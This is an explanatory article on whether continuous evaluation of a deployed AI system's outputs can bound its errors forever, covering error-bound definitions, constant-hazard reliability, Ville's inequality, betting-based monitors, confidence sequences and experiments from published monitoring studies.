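# Can continuous evaluation of an AI system's outputs guarantee a bound on its errors indefinitely?

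## What could a guaranteed bound on errors without an end date mean?

Continuous evaluation is the practice of checking an AI system's outputs for as long as people use the system, instead of testing it once before release. A test before release covers only the questions, software and facts of the time, all of which change. Many developers, customers and regulators would like continuous evaluation to guarantee that errors will stay below some limit however long the system runs. Statisticians, computer scientists and safety engineers have all proved guarantees of roughly this kind, but they have proved different things, and some meanings of "bound on errors" are far stronger than others.

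### An assistant that answers a million questions a day

Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a day and has no planned retirement date. That is a modest number. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 29,000 messages a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The assistant's output stream is the ordered sequence of its answers, with no fixed last item. An error is an answer that breaks a stated standard of correctness or safety, such as a wrong drug dose. A judge, who may be a person, a program or another model, reads some of the answers and labels each one as an error or not. Labels cost money, so assume for now that the judge labels a thousand answers a day and never makes a mistake. A monitor is the procedure that uses the labels to decide when to raise an alarm.

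The error rate is the probability that an output is an error or, where errors differ in severity, the average loss. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which an input arrives, the system makes a decision, the correct answer becomes known, and the monitor records a loss between 0 and 1.

Real streams undergo distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or the correct answers. A flu season changes what people ask the assistant, a software update changes the assistant, and an election changes the right answer to a question about who governs. Such changes violate the convenient assumption that the stream is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each case is drawn independently from the same unchanging source. Timans and colleagues add, drawing on earlier work,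 that a useful model ought to change the world it operates in, so shift can be a sign that the system is useful.

### Six promises

Let X_t be 1 if output t is an error and 0 otherwise. Let r_t be the error rate at output t given everything that came before, and let ε be the limit on the error rate. The monitor raises its first alarm at output τ, which is infinite if it never raises one. If the limit is breached, the breach starts at output ν.

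| Promise | For the assistant | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| No error ever | With 99% probability it never gives a wrong answer | P(X_t = 0 for every t) ≥ 1 − δ |
| A finite total of errors | It gives at most 500 wrong answers in its whole life | X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + … ≤ B |
| A long-run error rate below a limit | The share of wrong answers since launch settles at or below 1 in 1,000 | lim sup (X_1 + … + X_n)/n ≤ ε |
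| An error rate below the limit in every recent window | Over the latest million answers, on whatever day one looks, the error rate averages at most 1 in 1,000 | (r_{t−w+1} + … + r_t)/w ≤ ε for every t ≥ w |
| A bounded chance of false alarm | While the error rate stays within the limit, the chance that an alarm ever sounds is at most 5% | P(τ < ∞) ≤ α if r_t ≤ ε for every t |
| A bounded detection delay | After a breach starts, an alarm follows within 20,000 answers, with 95% probability | P(τ ≤ ν + D, given no alarm before ν) ≥ 1 − β |

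A guarantee that an assistant never errs is stronger than a guarantee that it makes a finite number of errors, which is stronger than a guarantee that its long-run error rate is zero. For example, an assistant that errs only on answers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers makes 1,000 errors in its first million answers. Its error rate falls toward zero, but its total number of errors grows without limit.

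A low long-run error rate can also include bad stretches. Suppose the assistant makes no errors for 1,000 days and then gets every answer wrong for a day. It has given a million wrong answers, yet its lifetime error rate is 1 in 1,001, just inside the limit. A limit on the error rate in every recent window would rule this out. Published methods also differ in whether they track the lifetime average or more recent risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the lifetime approach, with an alarm that sounds when a lower bound on the average risk since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. Timans and colleagues instead test the risk at each moment, and point out that one can compute the running average from the momentary risks but not the reverse.

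The window promise limits the error rate, not the number of errors, because if every answer has the same small chance of being wrong, some window will eventually contain too many errors through bad luck. With windows of a million answers, though, that could take longer than the age of the universe.

Bounds on false alarms and detection delay describe the monitor, not the assistant's errors. Both could hold while the assistant got steadily worse, as long as the alarm sounded on time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) makes the bound on false alarms the formal requirement, then looks for the fastest detection among the monitors that meet it. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets the requirement, but the requirement is harder to meet for one that checks the data every day, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

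### Why no fixed error probability is small enough

No system with a constant chance of error can be guaranteed never to make one. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no error in n answers is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, this chance is 37% after a million answers, which the assistant gives on its first day, and about 0.005% after ten million. A smaller p slows this decline but doesn't stop it. For a 99% chance of a year without an error, the assistant would need an error probability of about one in 36 billion, and for a decade, about one in 363 billion.

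Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard. It gives the assistant a half-life of roughly 693,000 answers, or under 17 hours, by which point it has a 50% chance of having failed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the same model roughly fits how AI agents fail on software and reasoning tasks, with task length measured by how long a human would need. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about a seventieth of the length at which it succeeds half the time, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the length by about ten. Under a constant hazard, an assistant that has gone a month without errors is exactly as likely to fail on its next answer as it was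 at launch.

Real errors need not be independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the power formula only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from a mistake midway through a task and because dependence between steps can make an error-free run much more or less likely than the formula predicts. Recovery is little help to the assistant, because its wrong answer has already reached a user. Dependence matters more, because if the assistant's errors cluster, the error-free stretches between clusters are longer than the error rate alone would suggest.

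### When an endless clean record has a positive chance

A more general calculation does without independence. Let p_t be the probability that output t is an error given that no earlier output was. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of no error in the first n outputs is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this product as the objective for a learning agent, with irreparable harm in place of error. The paper contrasts it with the usual objective in online learning, which allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step goes to zero.

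The infinite product is above zero exactly when no p_t equals 1 and the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite. Since 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the p_t shrink towards zero, so from some point on they are all below one half. For these p_t, 1 − p_t ≥ e^(−2p_t), which keeps the product of all the later factors above zero. The finitely many earlier factors can make the whole product zero only if one of them is zero, which requires some p_t to equal 1.

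A shrinking chance of error is therefore not enough. Suppose the chance of error is 1/t at output t, starting from t = 2. The chance of a clean record through output n is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (n − 1)/n, which cancels to 1/n. That is one in a million at the end of the assistant's first day, and it goes to zero. If the chance of error is 1/t² instead, the product is (n + 1)/(2n), which never falls below one half. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the condition to a system that keeps modifying itself, and studies schedules in which the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n falls like 1/n^p with p above 1.

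Labels alone cannot confirm that a system follows such a schedule, so confidence in a summable schedule has to rest on knowledge of how the system works. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below p, a judge needs about 3/p labelled outputs from an unchanging source, all of them correct. Under the 1/t² schedule, the error rate at output one million is one in a trillion. Confirming that rate would take about three trillion labelled outputs, but the stream has produced only a million by then.

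Redundancy is one possible mechanism. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At a 1% error rate per step, failure would be expected after about 100 steps. For every move, their system generated new answers until one led by three votes, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted, and it completed the puzzle without errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If single attempts are right 99% of the time and err independently, a lead of seven votes at the end of the assistant's first day, rising to nine after a year, would be enough for the chance of error to fall as fast as 1/t².

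This argument depends on the votes' errors being independent. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long and malformed answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. If the model's most likely answer is wrong on one question in a million, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win, and the hazard is constant again.

Another mechanism is a state from which failure is impossible. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems subject to random disturbances at each step. It proves that a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting point if and only if the safe region contains a smaller region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Once the system is inside, its p_t is exactly zero.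 The paper's method finds this inner region from the equations of motion and uses a finite sample of disturbances only to bound the chance of getting there safely. The method requires known, continuous dynamics and i.i.d. disturbances from a known, bounded set. A robot arm might meet these conditions, but it is hard to see what the inner region would be for an assistant that takes questions from the public.

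A falling failure rate in the data is weaker evidence than it appears. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the hazard of AI agents declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same declining curve, because the tasks with higher hazards tend to fail first and leave the safer ones behind. The same selection would occur among many copies of the assistant if half had an error probability of one in 10,000 per answer and half had one in a billion. After a million answers each, practically all the riskier copies would have erred. The hazard among the copies with clean records would then be one in a billion, 50,000 times lower than the average at launch, although no copy had improved and every one would eventually err.

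### What has happened and what will happen

Suppose the judge labels 1,000 answers drawn at random from yesterday's million and finds no errors. The developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3,000 of the million were wrong, because if 3,000 were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. This claim needs no assumption about how the system produced the answers, since the only randomness is in the choice of sample. Without such an assumption, though, the claim places no limit on tomorrow's errors. If the developer installs a faulty update overnight, every answer tomorrow may be wrong and the claim about yesterday will still be true.

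Predicting future errors from past results requires an assumption, usually that the results are i.i.d., and even then we can predict only a short way ahead with high confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers safety software that must respond correctly each time a plant needs it. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, 4,602 correct responses in a row give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be correct. The probability is 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000. An assessor who commits to only a few features of that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs more than ten times as many correct responses in a row to make the same claims.

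As the number of future responses grows without limit, the worst-case probability that all of them will be correct shrinks to the probability that the software has no faults. Under the uniform prior, which gives perfection no weight, it shrinks to zero, because the chance of failure on the next response after t correct ones falls like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all t is infinite. After a single observed failure, the worst case is zero for any prior beliefs, since a system that has failed cannot be free of faults.

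Doubt about the i.i.d. assumption weakens the guarantee further. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a sceptical assessor who allows that test results may be correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence that the failure rate is below a limit rises to a maximum and then falls towards zero. A very long failure-free record is equally consistent with a reliable system and with one whose tests all pass or fail together, in which case passes after the first add no evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an exception, which is again a system that might be free of faults. Its example is a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it has none. For such a system, failure-free tests do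 not eventually undermine confidence.

Timans and colleagues make the same distinction between past and future. If the source of cases never changes, then once a monitor has established that the error rate is below the limit, that result holds permanently and the developer could stop labelling. If the source may change, their monitor keeps running and tests only whether the error rate has exceeded the limit so far.

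## How can evaluation go on forever without piling up false alarms?

A monitor that runs indefinitely could raise a false alarm at any check. Even if each false alarm is unlikely, the probability of at least one can approach 100% as checks accumulate. Statisticians can still keep that probability below a chosen limit, such as 5%, over the assistant's whole lifetime, using a method from the mathematics of gambling.

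### Why an ordinary test eventually fails a healthy system

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 1% and the assistant's true rate is exactly 1%. Every evening the developer pools all the labels since launch and runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The test raises an alarm if the pool contains so many errors that a 1% error rate would produce that many only about 5% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm on any one evening is about 5%.

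Once the pool has grown a hundredfold, though, the old labels make up only a hundredth of it. The test is then almost independent of the earlier one and has another chance of about 5% of failing. An endless stream provides infinitely many such chances, so a false alarm is certain eventually.

A false alarm can also come early. With normally distributed data, a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of ten equal batches, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues trace warnings about this habit back to the 1940s. They also cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect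 more data.

One remedy is to divide δ, the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm, among all the tests. If the test on evening i has a false-alarm chance of 6δ/(π²i²), the chances add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. But this makes the monitor very insensitive. With δ at 5%, the test on the first anniversary could raise an alarm only on evidence that a healthy system would produce about once in 4.4 million tries. The tests are stricter than necessary because the method adds up their chances as if no two ever raised false alarms together, when tests on nearly the same data usually do. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) reports simulations in which dividing δ this way gave much looser bounds than a method based on betting.

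### Ville's inequality

Imagine a gambler who doubts that the error rate is within its limit. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each label arrives, bets some money that the output is an error. The odds are fair if the error rate is exactly at the limit, so the gambler cannot expect to gain when the rate is at or below it. If the rate is above the limit, a sensible gambler can grow rich, so the gambler's wealth is evidence of a breach.

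Markov's inequality shows how much wealth should count as convincing. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, the gambler's wealth W satisfies P(W ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ. Like the ordinary test's guarantee, this bound holds only at a single time fixed in advance.

Mathematicians call the wealth in a fair or losing game a supermartingale: given everything that has happened so far, the expected wealth after the next round is no higher than the wealth now. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero satisfies

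P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

The proof adds one step, which is to have the gambler quit on first reaching 20 dollars. Quitting means betting nothing from then on, so the game is still fair or losing, and the expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1 dollar. The gambler has at least 20 dollars after n rounds exactly when the wealth has reached 20 dollars by then. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most 5%. Since this holds for every n, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is also at most 5%.

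The developer therefore raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. Even if the developer checks the wealth every second for a century, the chance of ever raising a false alarm in that time is at most δ, though this does not limit the chance of missing a real breach.

### An alarm after 73 labels

The wealth after t labels is

W_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − ε)) × (1 + λ_2(z_2 − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

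Here z_i is the label on the i-th checked output, equal to 1 for an error, 0 for a correct output, or a loss in between, and ε is the limit on the error rate. The gambler chooses the stake λ_i before seeing z_i. It must lie between 0 and 1/ε, and the upper limit keeps the wealth from becoming negative. If r_i is the error rate at output i, the expected value of that output's factor is 1 + λ_i(r_i − ε). This is at most 1 whenever r_i ≤ ε, so the gambler can't expect to profit while the error rate stays within the limit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed products of this form into a general method for estimating averages. Statisticians call each factor an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

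Take a limit of 1%, a true error rate of 5% and a δ of 0.05, so that the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. Because wealth multiplies, the best fixed stake is the one that maximises the average growth of its logarithm:

0.05 ln(1 + 0.99λ) + 0.95 ln(1 − 0.01λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.04. With this stake, every error multiplies the wealth by 5 and every correct output multiplies it by about 0.96. The log-wealth grows by about 0.041 per label on average, so the wealth takes roughly 73 labels to reach 20, where its log is about 3.0. The alarm sounds if the third error comes within the first 47 labelled outputs, or the fourth within the first 87.

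At a thousand labels a day, 73 labels take less than two hours. In that time the assistant gives about 73,000 answers, about 3,650 of them wrong. A smaller breach takes longer to detect. If the true rate is 2%, detection takes about 765 labels even with the best stake. Stricter control of false alarms requires fewer extra labels. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number from 73 to only about 167, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δ.

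Larger stakes do not always bring faster alarms. With a stake of 13, the gambler slowly loses money even against a system that errs 5% of the time. A stake of 100 would lose everything on the first correct output. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and rule it out because a gambler with no money cannot profit from later evidence.

In practice nobody knows in advance that the true rate will be 5%. One solution is to divide the starting dollar equally among three gamblers, whose stakes suit true rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. Their combined wealth is still a supermartingale. If the true rate turns out to be 5%, the second gambler needs at most about 27 extra labels to make up for starting with a third of a dollar. Another solution is to adjust the stake after each label, using the error rate observed so far.

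### Intervals that hold at all times

An evaluator can also use the same game to estimate the error rate. The evaluator runs a separate game against every possible value of the rate and, after each label, keeps only the values whose games have never reached 1/δ. The game against the true value is fair, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of remaining values contains the true rate simultaneously after every label. Statisticians call this series of sets, usually intervals, a confidence sequence.

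An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size. A confidence sequence has to spread the same 5% over infinitely many sample sizes, so its intervals are wider. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula. For labels between 0 and 1 from a source with a constant error rate, it puts the true rate within

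0.85 √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/t)

of the observed rate at every t. With δ at 5%, this is about 2.1 times the half-width of an ordinary interval, at its widest, after a thousand labels, 2.2 times after a million and 2.3 times after a billion. To match the ordinary interval's precision, a developer would need four to five times as many labels. Howard and colleagues also constructed a version that stays within twice the ordinary width while the number of labels grows by five orders of magnitude.

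The ratio barely grows because ln ln t grows so slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that ln ln t is only about 5.2 when t is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. No method can remove this term, because the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem on how far averages stray from their true value, implies that the intervals cannot shrink faster than √(ln ln t / t). *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) adds that an interval tighter at very large sample sizes must be looser at small ones, because both share the same allowance of mistakes.

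A developer who needs the guarantee only for a limited period can use narrower intervals. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct intervals that hold from a starting sample size m up to a chosen multiple of it, such as 10m. A multiple of 1 gives the ordinary interval, and an infinite multiple gives a confidence sequence. The guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as m grows. A limited horizon suits a clinical trial, which has a maximum number of patients. The assistant has no planned end date, so its developer would need a new horizon each time the old one ran out, and each would bring a new 5% chance of a mistake.

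### Comparing a deployed model with its past

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied these tools to monitoring deployed models. They introduced an alarm rule that compares the average error rate since launch with the original error rate, so it needs no fixed limit such as 1%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* later extended the rule to cheaper labels by combining a few true labels with many produced by a model.

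The upper bound U on the original error rate comes from a sample labelled before launch and has a chance δ_S of being too low. The lower bound L_t on the average error rate since launch comes from a confidence sequence and has a chance δ_T of ever being too high. The alarm sounds when L_t exceeds U plus a tolerance, which is the largest increase the developer will accept.

If the true increase is within the tolerance, an alarm can sound only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of this is at most δ_S + δ_T, no matter how long the monitor runs.

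One experiment used a neural network trained to read clean handwritten digits. The researchers fed it batches of 50 images, either clean or altered in one of three ways: blurred as if by motion, shifted and distorted by a geometric transformation, or overlaid with a zigzag line. The monitor had to detect an increase of more than 10% in the error rate. They repeated the procedure 50 times for each condition. Only the geometric transformation consistently raised the alarm, although it arguably looks the least harmful to a human. The result held for five separately trained networks. In a similar test on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised the alarm.

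A monitor that reacts to every change would raise many correct but useless alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an older betting method that tests whether the data are still i.i.d. Its wealth behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The method also missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the shifted data were themselves i.i.d.

### What newer monitors add

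Betting can test more than an error rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* uses it to test a model of how an agent's surroundings behave. A robust model gives a range for the probability of each possible next event, for example that a robot's move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet is fair if its expected payoff per dollar staked is at most one dollar for every probability in the range. A bet that pays $1.10 on success and $0.40 on failure is fair, since its expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.995. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such models, if any monitor meets the false-alarm bound, some betting monitor also meets it and never sounds its first alarm later.

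The researchers tested their monitors on 925 combinations of environment and model. The model was correct in 148 of them, and in each of these, fewer than 5% of the 300 simulated runs produced a false alarm. The choice of bets greatly affected how quickly a monitor detected a wrong model. In one example, an agent walks along a line of 13 cells in a wind that the model leaves out. A gambler who knew about the wind would need about 130 steps on average to raise an alarm. A monitor that learned the odds separately for each cell and direction took about 2,100, while one that used the agent's position to pool evidence across cells took about 350.

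The assistant's developer could borrow this idea and bet more heavily on, say, medical questions, but that would change the claim being tested. If the error rate were 3% on medical questions and 0.5% on the rest, the overall rate could be below 1% and the gambler could still grow rich. An alarm would then mean that the error rate on some kind of question had exceeded the limit. That may be what the developer wants to know, but it isn't evidence that the overall rate had exceeded the limit.

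*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) deliberately makes this kind of choice for models that predict loan defaults. Its monitor bets each month on whether the model still separates risky loans from safe ones as strongly as it should, and is designed to ignore a general rise or fall in defaults.

Frequent updates can also make a false alarm very likely, because a developer who starts a new game at δ = 5% after every update takes a new 5% chance of one each time. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives a single guarantee for a language-model system whose model, document collection, search component or thresholds may change as often as the operator likes. But the operator must calibrate and certify each new version before deploying it, and every attempt at certification uses up part of one overall allowance. In a test with the language model Qwen2.5 on exam questions, the monitor raised an alarm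 on every harmful shift and on no harmless one. Its detection rate rose from 31% to 99.6% as the miss rate went from two to four percentage points above the permitted rate.

### Conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee has few conditions, but a developer can break some of them without noticing. Podkopaev and Ramdas require a loss with a known maximum. Without one, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of a million would add 1 to the average loss, but a sample of a thousand outputs would almost certainly not include it. The wealth formula with a fixed limit requires only that losses are never negative, which keeps the wealth from falling below zero.

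The labels also have to be correct. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of good answers as errors, a test of whether the error rate exceeds 1% will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the assistant makes no errors.

The bound holds only if the gambler places each bet before the label is known. A developer can easily break this rule by tuning the stakes on a month of labels and then recalculating that month's wealth with the new stakes. Running ten monitors and reporting only the highest wealth also breaks the bound, but averaging their wealth preserves it if the developer sets the weights in advance.

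Each bet also has to actually be fair. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several monitors that watch for wrong answers while a language model works through maths problems. One of them, an anytime-valid method that relies on several trained estimates of probability distributions, exceeded its false-alarm limit on a model from the company Mistral when the limit was 5% or 10%. A likely reason is that Ville's inequality applies to the true probabilities, and a bet that is fair under estimated probabilities may favour the gambler under the true ones.

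Finally, the developer has to state ε and δ in advance. Someone who ran unrelated games against several limits and reported only the one that produced an alarm would have more than a 5% chance of reporting a false alarm. A confidence sequence relaxes this condition for ε because it covers every possible error rate at once, so a regulator can compare it with a limit chosen years later.

The data do not have to be i.i.d., which is important for an assistant whose users react to its earlier answers. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that even exchangeability, the weaker assumption that the order of the cases carries no information, is hard to justify for deployed language models.

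The claim being tested determines how much the data may vary. If the claim is that the error rate never exceeds 1% at any moment, the wealth formula allows any dependence between outputs and any changes in the rate below that limit. The betting method for estimating an unknown rate also allows dependence, but requires a constant rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the average error rate since launch with a method from Howard and colleagues that works even when the rate drifts.

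The distinction can decide whether an alarm is false. Suppose the assistant has an error rate of 0.5% in its first year and 1.4% in its second. Its average since launch never exceeds 1%, but a gambler who raises the stakes in the second year can still reach 20 dollars. The alarm would be correct if the 1% limit applied at every moment, but false if it applied to the average since launch. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared bounds in a simulation of gradual drift. Only the bound from Howard and colleagues remained valid for the average, and the monitor based on it consistently detected the harmful increase. Even that monitor needs one sample to be i.i.d., the one from before launch that sets the baseline.

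## Does the guarantee cover missed failures as well as false alarms?

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of an alarm while the assistant's error rate is within its limit, but not the chance that the monitor misses a failure. Statisticians have proved weaker guarantees against missed failures. Under these, the monitor will raise an alarm eventually, or after a delay that depends on the size of the breach and often on how long the assistant worked well beforehand.

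### Silence from the monitor

Timans and colleagues treat monitoring as a choice between two hypotheses about r_t, the error rate at output t:

H0: r_t ≤ ε for every t

H1: r_t > ε for at least one t

The false-alarm lemma applies Ville's inequality to the wealth process. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and so does one that ignores the labels and raises an alarm at random on launch day with 5% probability. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence of a low error rate only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm had the rate been high.

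A second lemma shows that if the error rate exceeds the limit at all but finitely many outputs, the alarm eventually sounds with probability 1. During a breach, the log of the wealth grows by some positive amount per label on average, and chance fluctuations in that average shrink as labels accumulate, so the wealth eventually reaches any fixed threshold. The proof requires the breach to last, and the stakes and the excess over the limit to stay above some positive level. Under H1, even a single output above the limit counts as a breach, but no monitor can reliably detect one that short.

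Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition for eventual detection with i.i.d. data. There must be a list of events, each concerning a finite number of outputs, such that every faulty behaviour makes at least one of them more likely than any acceptable behaviour could. For a limit on the error rate, one event is enough. With a 1% limit, the event "this output is an error" has a probability of at most 1% for every acceptable system and more than 1% for every unacceptable one. Any breach, however slight, can therefore be detected eventually, though the wait may be very long.

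The sequential probability ratio test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, bounds both kinds of mistake. It compares two specific hypotheses and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. Suppose the assistant's error rate is either 1% or 5%, and the developer allows a 5% chance of each wrong verdict. The test then needs about 107 labels on average if the rate is 1% and about 64 if it is 5%. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of work in this field, explains that for i.i.d. data, no test with the same error limits needs fewer labels on average under either hypothesis. Later versions that cover whole ranges of error rates usually include an indifference zone, a gap between the two ranges where the limits on wrong verdicts don't apply. Wald's test also ends when it reaches a verdict, so it can't detect a later rise in the assistant's error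 rate.

### Betting that the system is good

A developer who wants positive evidence of a low error rate can reverse the bets. The gambler now bets on correct outputs, and the wealth after t labels is

(1 + λ_1(ε − z_1)) × (1 + λ_2(ε − z_2)) × … × (1 + λ_t(ε − z_t)).

If the error rate is constant and above the limit, the bets lose on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the wealth does reach 20, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the best stake is about 0.505. Each correct output then raises the wealth by about 0.5%, and each error halves it. The wealth takes roughly 1,940 labels to reach 20, or about two days at a thousand labels a day.

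Timans and colleagues apply this test to a set of possible settings for a model. If the source of cases never changes, settings certified as safe stay certified, and more can be certified later.

If the source can change, the same wealth of 20 is much weaker evidence. The game is certain to be a losing one only if the rate exceeds the limit at every output. Winning is therefore evidence against the claim that the rate was always too high, but the rate could still have been too high most of the time or be too high now.

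### The cost of a good record

A long run of good outputs makes the ordinary monitor slower to detect a failure. Starting with one dollar, the gambler with a fixed stake of 4.04 needed about 73 labels to detect an error rate of 5%. Suppose the assistant first gives 1,000 labelled outputs without an error. Each one multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 0.96, so after all 1,000 the gambler has about a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

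The clean record lowered the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by 41.2, and a 5% error rate raises it by about 0.041 per label. The gambler therefore needs about 1,000 labels to recover the original dollar and about 1,070 to reach 20 dollars. By then the assistant has given about 54,000 wrong answers since the breach began, compared with 3,650 if the breach had started at launch. A 5% error rate that lasted only one day would more likely than not end before the alarm sounded. At this stake, each clean label delays the alarm by about one label, so a clean year would delay it by about a year.

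Timans and colleagues derive the general pattern for a breach that starts at time T and exceeds the limit by μ. With a small fixed stake λ, the worst-case delay grows like

(ln(1/δ) + T)/(λμ).

The worst case in their derivation is an error-free record before the breach.

A gambler can avoid these losses by adapting the stakes. In their experiments, Timans and colleagues use the stake

λ = (m − ε)/(s² + (m − ε)²),

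where m and s² are the mean and variance of the labels so far. The stake is zero whenever m is below the limit, and they cap it at 1/(2ε). This gambler bets nothing during the 1,000 clean labels and still has the full dollar when the breach begins. But the average over the whole record then takes about 250 labels to rise above 1%, and the first bets after that are small. The alarm takes roughly 570 labels in all. After a clean year the gambler would not place a first bet until about 91,000 labels, or three months, into the breach.

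Calculating m and s² from a sliding window, such as the latest 200 labels, makes the stakes respond faster. The false-alarm bound still holds, because each stake depends only on earlier labels. But short windows are noisy. With a window of 50, a single error looks like an error rate of 2%, so the gambler bets after every stray error and loses money on a healthy system. A developer could also calculate the wealth from only the latest labels, which would erase old losses. But this would in effect start a new game at every label, so the lifetime bound on false alarms would no longer hold.

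### Experiments with images and a ship's turbine

Timans and colleagues measured how the betting method trades off false alarms against delay in raising an alarm. They set both the limit on the error rate and δ to 10%, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They compared the method with a naive rule that raises an alarm as soon as the observed average error rate exceeds the limit.

In one experiment, a model trained on photographs of everyday objects had to flag any image of a different kind. Over 1,500 steps, the researchers raised the share of house-number pictures by five percentage points every 200 steps. False flags and missed outliers both counted as errors. The researchers monitored many cut-offs for flagging an image, and counted a cut-off as having too many false alarms if more than 10% of its trials had a false alarm.

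| Labels used | Average delay, naive rule | Cut-offs with too many false alarms, naive rule | Average delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps |
| Latest 200 | 180 steps | 4% | 355 steps |
| Latest 50 | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps |
| Latest 10 | 37 steps | 73% | 394 steps |

The betting monitor raised no false alarm in any trial at any cut-off, although its allowance was 10%. This is partly because the allowance has to cover an endless stream, and these streams were short. Some of the monitor's extra delay therefore comes from limiting false alarms beyond the end of the experiment.

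More labels shortened the delay. With 50 labels per step and a window of 50 steps, the average delay fell from 349 steps to 131, although the monitor used about 6,550 labels in those 131 steps.

Another experiment used satellite images taken over 16 years. The model proposed a set of possible land uses for each image, and it made an error when the set left out the right one. The researchers trained it on the first 11 years and tested it on the last five, moving to a new year every 365 steps of a 2,000-step run. The betting monitor again raised no false alarms, but it was 262 steps late on average with all the labels and 239 with a one-year window. The naive rule was 166 and 137 steps late, but it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 2% to 3% of the cut-offs.

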